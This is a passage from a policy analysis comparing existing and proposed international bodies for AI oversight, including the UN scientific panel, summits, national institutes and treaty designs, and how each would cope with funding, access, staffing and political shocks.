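They also criticize the report's use of evidence. The report warns that the companies building AI systems carry out many of the safety assessments, but it relies heavily on results from developers, or from groups close to them, when it describes what AI can do. The criticism is fair, but disclosure cannot solve the problem. The Panel may only analyze existing research, not run its own tests, and much of the research on the newest models comes from the companies that made them. The Panel could still label each result by who produced it and treat a company's unrepeated results with more caution.

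Another complaint is that the report presents a broad consensus when 40 experts from different fields must have disagreed. Tucker and colleagues also think it gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk more space than the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this reflects the interests of some prominent members. Whether the balance is wrong depends on how likely one thinks catastrophes are, and events since July have strengthened the case for the Panel's emphasis. But the Panel could still explain how it chose its topics.

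Tucker and colleagues propose that the Panel publish its method for reaching conclusions, release records of its deliberations, and show disagreements openly. A standing committee would manage members' interests, with rules on when they must step aside. Governments would pay into a common pool, and the UN would separate the Panel's scientific work from its secretariat, which the editors' reporting lines already do in part. Pooled money would be the most useful change because it would stop donors from tying gifts to particular briefs. However, the Panel would still depend on gifts, and pooling would not help if all the donors were rich countries.

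The critics and their publisher also have ties, which they disclose. Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

The UN has responded at least once since then. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. This followed an investigation by Byline Times, a British news outlet, into links between the Panel and donors who had financed AI companies the Panel assessed. The acknowledgement is a start, but it falls well short of the published declarations, donation amounts and rules on stepping aside that Tucker and colleagues had asked for.

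### The safety report, the summits and the institutes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers some of the same ground without a UN mandate. Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, leads it. Over 30 countries and international organizations nominate representatives to an advisory panel, which gives only technical feedback. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, provide the secretariat. This arrangement works quickly and keeps governments away from the conclusions, but it depends on one government's goodwill and one scientist's reputation. Because Bengio leads this report and co-chairs the UN panel, agreement between the two groups' reports is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate teams would be.

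The AI summits have no permanent staff. Britain hosted the first in 2023, South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second in 2024, and France and India hosted the next two in 2025 and 2026. Each host organized the meeting and set the agenda, and the official theme moved from safety to action to impact. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, but there was no summit office to check whether they did.

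Governments have three main options, each offering more continuity than the last. They can leave the secretariat with each host, which costs nothing extra and keeps the host's leaders interested, but lets every new host drop its predecessor's unfinished work. The previous, current and next hosts can share the work, as they do in the G20 group of large economies. This preserves some memory, but the staff still work for governments, and one reluctant host can stall the arrangement for three years. Governments can also set up a permanent office, most easily inside an existing organization such as the OECD. This would be the best choice because the office could track companies' promises from one summit to the next. But it would take on its host organization's membership and politics, and China, which does not belong to the OECD, might stay away.

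The network of national AI institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The network has no treaty, headquarters or budget of its own. Employees of the member institutes run joint tests and compare methods while staying on their institutes' payrolls. In late 2025 the members removed the word "safety" from the network's name, and Britain became its coordinator.

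The network is the most technically capable of these bodies because its people test models as their job, but each tester answers to a national government. Membership gave Britain no right to new American models when the White House asked developers to withhold them in September 2026. An international secretariat could use the institutes' methods and borrow their equipment, but it could not rely on them to share results that a member government wanted to keep to itself.

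The table compares the five arrangements. Its last column is a judgment about which government or group could most easily disrupt each one.

| Body | Staff | Money | Location | Expertise | Who could disrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Its own Secretariat, with many rules still unwritten | Dues by postal-union class, project income, and gifts the Council approves, including from companies | Shanghai | Depends on whom the Secretariat hires | China, as host and probable largest payer |
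| UN scientific panel | 21 people from UN offices and agencies | Gifts from three governments and one foundation | No host in the resolution, but the UN digital office coordinates | 40 scientists, four of them at American technology companies | The General Assembly at its 2027 review, or the donors |
| International AI Safety Report | UK AI Security Institute and Mila | Chiefly the British government | London and Montreal | Independent scientists under Yoshua Bengio | The British government |
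| AI summits | The host government's officials | The host government | Moves with each summit | Whatever the host can call on | The next host |
| Network of national AI institutes | Members' own employees | Members' own budgets | None, with Britain coordinating | Full-time model testers | The United States, through its companies |

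## Complete designs compared

Researchers have proposed several international bodies that, unlike the existing ones, could demand a model from its developer. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, counts 49 proposals for new institutions and sorts them into seven types, from panels that summarize the science to agencies that enforce rules. Four designs best show the range because their staffs would do very different jobs.

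### An agency that tests and inspects

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) sets out an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its staff would write safety standards, check that companies and data centers meet them, and help other countries share in AI's benefits. The last task follows the IAEA's double mandate, which gives countries without a nuclear industry a reason to belong.

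The agency would grow in stages. First, national institutes would test new models and learn to share their results, and the AI summits would turn companies' promises into common standards. The staff would then start checking compliance, at first by comparing what companies publish with what outside testers find, and eventually by auditing data centers. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards also started small, covering only research reactors and small power reactors around 1960.

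Countries that refused the agency's standards would lose access to the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this could work because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for the goods that nuclear exporters control.

This is the hardest of the four jobs for a secretariat. It would need secure computers, a right of entry, engineers who can test frontier models, and an income that the inspected companies cannot cut. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Robinson for a UN agency that the United States and China would set up by 2028. The paper warns that AI moves faster than diplomacy and that the industry might capture the agency. It suggests building some of the checks into the chips, so that inspectors could confirm compliance without seeing a country's private data.

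### A body that certifies national regulators

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) would leave the regulation of companies mostly to their own governments. The staff of its proposed International AI Organization would check whether each country's regulator had adopted and enforced the international standards, and certify the countries that passed. Members would refuse to import products whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell chips to that country. Similarly, the United States can already ban a country's airlines if its aviation authority falls short of international standards.

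The great advantage of this design is that it protects companies' secrets. American regulators would see American companies' secrets and Chinese regulators would see Chinese ones, while the international staff would see mainly how the regulators worked. Trager and colleagues call the national regulators a "firewall". The drawback is that the staff depend on regulators for nearly everything they know. Smaller countries could ask the staff to monitor their companies for them, which would save them the cost of building a regulator.

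Trager and colleagues suggest that the governing body could elect the staff for limited terms, with regional quotas. This is the weakest part of the plan, because the staff would owe their jobs to the governments they assess. It is also surprising, because Ranjit Lall, a coauthor, found in his own survey that organizations with more independent staff perform better.

Certification would be harder for AI than for airlines. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that governments regulate similar subjects in very different ways. Of the 17 jurisdictions that define which models their rules cover, 15 use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea set a numerical threshold on a property of the model itself. The staff would therefore often be comparing rules that do not cover the same models.

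### A small office for the national institutes

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed a secretariat for the network shortly before its first meeting. A few permanent posts would probably go to the British and American institutes, and one to three others would rotate among the remaining core members. Countries with established institutes would vote, and other countries could join working groups. Companies could only be observers, which Adan and colleagues hoped would limit capture.

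The office would arrange joint tests, maintain shared methods and pass information between institutes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025 and found no later one that the network had published. The United States did not take part in the third. A secretariat could probably have kept the series going, but it could not have made the United States take part.

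Staff would be scarce even for an office this small. *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, from the American think tank CSIS, points out that many AI forums already compete for the time of a small group of government experts.

### The technical body in a treaty to halt AI development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for this purpose. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that several existing models exceed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval at the site from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Governments would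 also move every cluster of more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities.

A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of tracking chips, checking how data centers use them and deciding which research to restrict. Its director-general would serve a four-year term, renewable once. In an emergency the director-general could change a training limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

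The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China. It would appoint the director-general, with the power to recall them, and set the budget, which only its members would fund. Either country could veto any of the technical body's decisions, and the staff would have to give both governments everything they received or produced. The staff would therefore have great power over other countries but little independence from the two that matter most. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

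### Five shocks

In this comparison, each body has been running for some years and then suffers five shocks, one at a time. The assumptions below, the reasoning and the outcomes are the author's analysis, except where a source is cited. The testing agency sits in Geneva and has the $240 million budget, capped dues, reserve and 100 evaluators from the earlier examples. The certifying body has 30 technical experts and a larger number of lawyers and auditors. The institutes' office has 20 people and costs $5 million a year. The United States and China each pay half the cost of the technical body.

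Suppose the United States is the largest payer and leaves. The testing agency would lose 22 percent of its income. Its reserve would last a little over a year, after which the other members would have to pay 28 percent more to keep the budget level (240 ÷ 187.2 = 1.28). This would be painful but possible, since WHO members accepted a 20 percent rise in a similar position. But the agency could not replace its right to test American models. Belfield's chip rule would not bring the United States back, because American companies design most of the best chips.

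The certifying body needs less money, but Trager and colleagues recognize that one departure could set off others. They suggest that certified countries might have to ban AI from uncertified ones. If the United States left, such a ban would force a country that bought 70 percent of its AI services from American companies to give them up or leave too. Each departure would make membership less valuable to the remaining countries. If each country could choose what to ban, fewer would leave, but American companies would keep more customers and the United States would have less reason to return.

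The institutes' office could easily replace the money. If the United States had paid 40 percent of its budget, nine other members could cover that share for about $220,000 each. But the office would also lose one of its two permanent partners and whatever test results the American center had shared.

Scher and colleagues' treaty strongly discourages withdrawal. A country that leaves must give a year's notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters, and it risks sabotage or military strikes if it later works toward superintelligence. If the United States left anyway, the technical body would lose half its income, and China might be the only remaining member of the Executive Council. Because the council decides by consensus, China could then choose the director-general alone.

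*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, recommends limiting the share of the budget that any one funder or region provides. The UN caps each country's share, but a regional limit would also reduce the risk from allies, who may leave together. The technical body has two funders, so it could not meet any sensible limit.

The technical body copes best when a developer refuses to let the staff examine a new model. It can deny permission for a monitored training run if it cannot see the code and data, and without permission the developer cannot start the run.

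The testing agency has a right of access that only the developer's government can enforce. If that government will not act, the staff can report the refusal to the governing body. The atomic agency would next refer the case to the UN Security Council, where the United States or China could veto any action.

The certifying body's staff would learn of the refusal only if the national regulator told them, and a regulator protecting its country's leading company might not. Withdrawing the country's certificate would punish all its AI exporters for one company's refusal, so members would hesitate to do it. A gray list, like the one the Financial Action Task Force keeps alongside its black list to enforce its standards against money laundering, would give the staff a milder sanction to start with.

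The institutes' office can only ask an institute that has access to share its results. Adan and colleagues warn that companies may be less willing to sign voluntary agreements if they expect the results to be shared more widely, so pushing for this could lead to more refusals.

If developers hire away a third of the technical staff in a year, the testing agency loses 33 evaluators instead of the usual 20. Assuming each post stays empty for six months and the replacement works at half speed for another six, the agency loses 0.75 of a year's work per departure, or about 25 person-years in total, against 15 normally. It must also rewrite many of its tests, because the companies now employ the people who know them. Developers would have less reason to poach staff if no model could go on sale before the agency had tested it, since poaching would slow their own releases.

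The certifying body loses 10 of its 30 experts. They know fewer company secrets, so their leaving does less damage, and developers are probably less interested in hiring them. The certificates it has granted stay valid while its standards fall out of date, and few outsiders would notice. Members could lend the institutes' office replacements within weeks, unless the same companies were also hiring from the institutes, which is likely.

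The technical body is the least likely to suffer this shock, because companies barred from training larger models need fewer researchers. If it did, slower approvals would delay training. Either the United States or China could deliberately cause the same delay by recalling its inspectors.

A hostile host state hurts the testing agency most, because the agency cannot move a laboratory quickly and its computers hold companies' secrets. A second site with its own cluster would let it continue at about half capacity. The certifying body could work from almost anywhere. Trager and colleagues favor an independent non-profit for it, and one of their models is ICANN, the California corporation that manages the internet's address system. A non-profit is quicker to set up than a treaty organization, but it has no treaty immunity from the host's courts and laws.

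The institutes' office could move within weeks if its members took turns hosting it. *Safer together*, an article by the think tank The Future Society, notes that an international organization hosting the office could offer the member institutes legal immunity, though decisions would probably be slower. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) adds that a permanent secretariat may resist powerful members and still come under its host's influence. The United States and China would protect the technical body from most hosts, but it would have no such protection if either of them hosted it.

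In the final scenario, a major power demands that the staff suppress a finding. At the testing agency, the outcome depends largely on who controls publication. If the director-general does, the government has to persuade only one person. If reports come out on a fixed date unless two-thirds of the governing body vote to stop them, the government needs 24 votes on a board of 35, the size of the International Atomic Energy Agency's board.

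The certifying body is more exposed to political pressure because its findings are about governments. A report that a major power's regulator had failed would embarrass that country's officials and threaten a whole export industry. The nearest precedent is the pressure on World Bank analysts over China's ranking in the Doing Business report.

The institutes' office could not publish findings its leading members opposed, although another institute that had tested the same model could publish its own results. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, neither power can hide a finding from the other, but together they can hide it from everyone else. The director-general may publish details to reduce the risk of human extinction. Either power may veto the technical body's decisions, but a determined director-general could publish before the veto arrived. If recall requires consensus, one power could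 not then dismiss the director-general on its own, but it could block a second term.

In the table, "holds" means the staff can still do their main task, "bends" means they do it more slowly or less well, and "breaks" means they cannot do it or lose control of the result.

| Shock (author's analysis) | Testing agency | Certifying body | Institutes' office | Technical body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest payer leaves | Breaks if the payer is home to most developers | Bends, or breaks if other large markets follow | Bends | Breaks |
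| Developer refuses access | Bends, and breaks if its government agrees with it | Bends | Breaks | Holds |
| A third of technical staff leave | Bends | Bends | Bends | Holds, because training waits |
| Host turns hostile | Bends with a second site | Holds as a treaty body, may break as a non-profit | Holds if hosting rotates | Holds, unless the host is on the council |
| Major power wants a finding buried | Bends if publication is automatic | Breaks easily | Breaks, though another institute may publish | Holds against one power, breaks against both |

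The shocks are not equally likely or equally serious, so adding up the columns would be misleading. The technical body does well mainly because training cannot proceed without its approval, and because the United States and China watch each other. It is also the design governments are least likely to accept.

### Why powerful states may refuse to join

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), the political scientists Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal argue that governments shape institutions deliberately to serve their own interests. They predict that when a government cannot foresee how an institution's decisions will affect it, it will want more control and more flexibility, such as escape clauses or a chance to renegotiate. They also predict that the governments that contribute most will get the most say.

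All of this suggests that governments would want tight control over an AI secretariat. No government can tell which of its companies will fail a test in five years, and two countries would contribute most of the models. Trager and colleagues similarly conclude that powerful actors may stay out of a body they cannot influence. They suggest weighted votes, permanent seats or decisions by consensus, which in practice favor strong countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves board seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and each board chooses them for the next.

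The nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging. Trager and colleagues note that the great powers shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. In AI they are competing with each other, and each might use inspections to learn the other's secrets.

The same self-interest can also lead governments to want an independent staff, since their rivals cannot control it either. Suppose a country values reliable monitoring of a rival at 100, and findings against its own companies would do it 60 in harm. An independent staff gives it a net gain of 40. If both countries can veto findings about themselves, neither learns anything about the other, so neither gains. Each would gain the full 100 if it alone had a veto, but the other would never agree to that.

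These numbers are invented, and they assume two fairly equal rivals. A country that is far ahead has less to learn from inspections and more to hide. If the leader gains 50 from monitoring and loses 80 from it, it will stay out unless it gets a veto or another benefit worth more than 30. Scher and colleagues partly avoid this problem by letting the United States and China use their own inspectors and intelligence services to verify each other's compliance, so a veto over the staff does not leave either country unable to monitor the other.

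Other concessions would do less harm than a veto over findings. Governments could control the budget ceiling and the list of risks the staff test for. Scher and colleagues would limit surprise inspections to 20 a year in any country and let the inspected country approve the inspectors. The technical body would keep a list of the people each country had approved. Both concessions are reasonable in return for membership, provided that a government cannot remove names from its list once the council has called an inspection.

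Willing countries could also start without the others, as Trager and colleagues suggest, and expand later. A smaller group can agree faster and share more secrets among its members, but countries outside it may see its rules as illegitimate. Without the United States, the group would have few frontier developers to oversee.

The rational-design account is better at explaining treaties after the fact than at predicting them, because almost any clause can be shown to have suited somebody. It may also overstate what governments achieve by careful drafting, since Lall found only a weak link between an organization's formal rules and its independence in practice.

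### Checks on the staff

Governments that give up control will reasonably ask who can correct the staff. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a small body to judge whether AI companies have convincingly explained who can stop a project. It applies a similar test to the body itself, asking who can remove its members and who pays them, and would have it publish a yearly statement of its funding, decisions and mistakes. An oversight agency could do the same, though the list of mistakes, the most useful part of the statement, would also be the hardest to get reported honestly.

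An outside audit should cover the agency's evaluations as well as its accounts. If an agency completed 100 evaluations a year and five contained a serious mistake, outside experts who repeated ten at random would have a 42 percent chance of catching at least one of the five. Repeating 25 would raise the chance to 77 percent, but at 1,000 hours each this would take about 15 people working full-time for a year. Auditors could improve their chances by also repeating evaluations that a company or a government has challenged.

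The staff should publish the reasons for every finding, including the evidence, the doubts and any dissent, and note what they left out for security. This lets outsiders find errors. It also protects the staff, because a government that wants a different conclusion has to dispute the evidence.

A tribunal should hear employment disputes, such as the one over José Bustani's dismissal, and challenges to findings from companies and governments. Some companies and governments will bring challenges to gain time, so a finding should stand while the tribunal considers the case, with a deadline of perhaps 60 days. It should decide whether the staff followed their own rules and leave the technical judgment to a repeat test. Judges should stay in office until someone replaces them, so that no government can close the tribunal by blocking appointments, as the United States did at the World Trade Organization.

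Scher and colleagues propose unusually strong protections for whistleblowers. Governments could not punish people who report violations in good faith, or their families, and would offer them asylum. Confidentiality agreements that prevented such reports would be void. But the technical body would run the international reporting channel. An inspector who wanted to report the director-general would have to use the director-general's system or go to a government, which might use the report for its own purposes. The tribunal or the auditors should therefore run a channel for complaints about the secretariat.

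Periodic review would catch problems that no single complaint reveals. Scher and colleagues' treaty has a review conference every three years, since AI changes quickly. *Who Can Say No?* would dissolve its body after two years if no laboratory or investment fund had taken part. That suits a voluntary body, which might give false comfort if it continued without them. But if a treaty organization had an automatic end date, hostile members could close it by refusing to renew it, so it should continue unless its members vote to change it. The treaty should also fix the review dates, so that governments cannot call a review in response to an unwelcome finding.

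### When safeguards conflict

A limit on staff of any one nationality and a rule that recruits must have been out of the industry for two years are both sensible, but together they can leave a body short of staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Suppose that 500 people, inside and outside those companies, could lead a serious evaluation, and that half of them would accept the pay and the move. Suppose also that 60 percent are American or Chinese, that only three in ten have been out of the industry for two years, and that the body has 100 posts and allows at most 15 people of any one nationality.

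| Rule for people from industry | Willing candidates | Most the body could hire |
|---|---|---|
| Two years away from industry before joining | 75 | 60 |
| No waiting period, but no work on a former employer's models | 250 | 130 |

With the waiting period, 45 of the 75 candidates are American or Chinese, and the body can hire only 30 of them under the nationality cap. The 30 candidates from other countries bring the total to 60. Dropping the cap would raise it to 75, which is still too few. Without the waiting period, the body can fill every post and keep the cap. The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because people who have already left industry may be more willing to take a public salary. Still, a rule against working on a former employer's models gives most of the protection of a waiting period and excludes far fewer recruits.

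A company that expects the staff to publish every weakness has more reason to refuse a voluntary test. Secrecy would keep the company cooperative, but it would also make a suppressed finding much harder to detect. A legal right of access removes most of the conflict between openness and access, so it should come before ambitious publication rules.

Whistleblowing raises a related problem, because a protected disclosure could reveal a developer's secrets or instructions for a weapon. A spy might also pose as a whistleblower. Lawyers with security clearance who work outside the secretariat could receive such reports first and pass on only what the investigators need.

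Protecting the secretariat from pressure can also make powerful members more likely to leave. If the head has one long term, the financial reserve lasts several years and the staff have permanent contracts, an angry government has few ways to show its displeasure short of withdrawing, so it may withdraw. The treaty could give each member the right to publish a reply beside any finding and to demand one repeat test by a laboratory it does not choose. These rights would let a government's leaders show people at home that they had challenged a finding, without letting them stop its publication.
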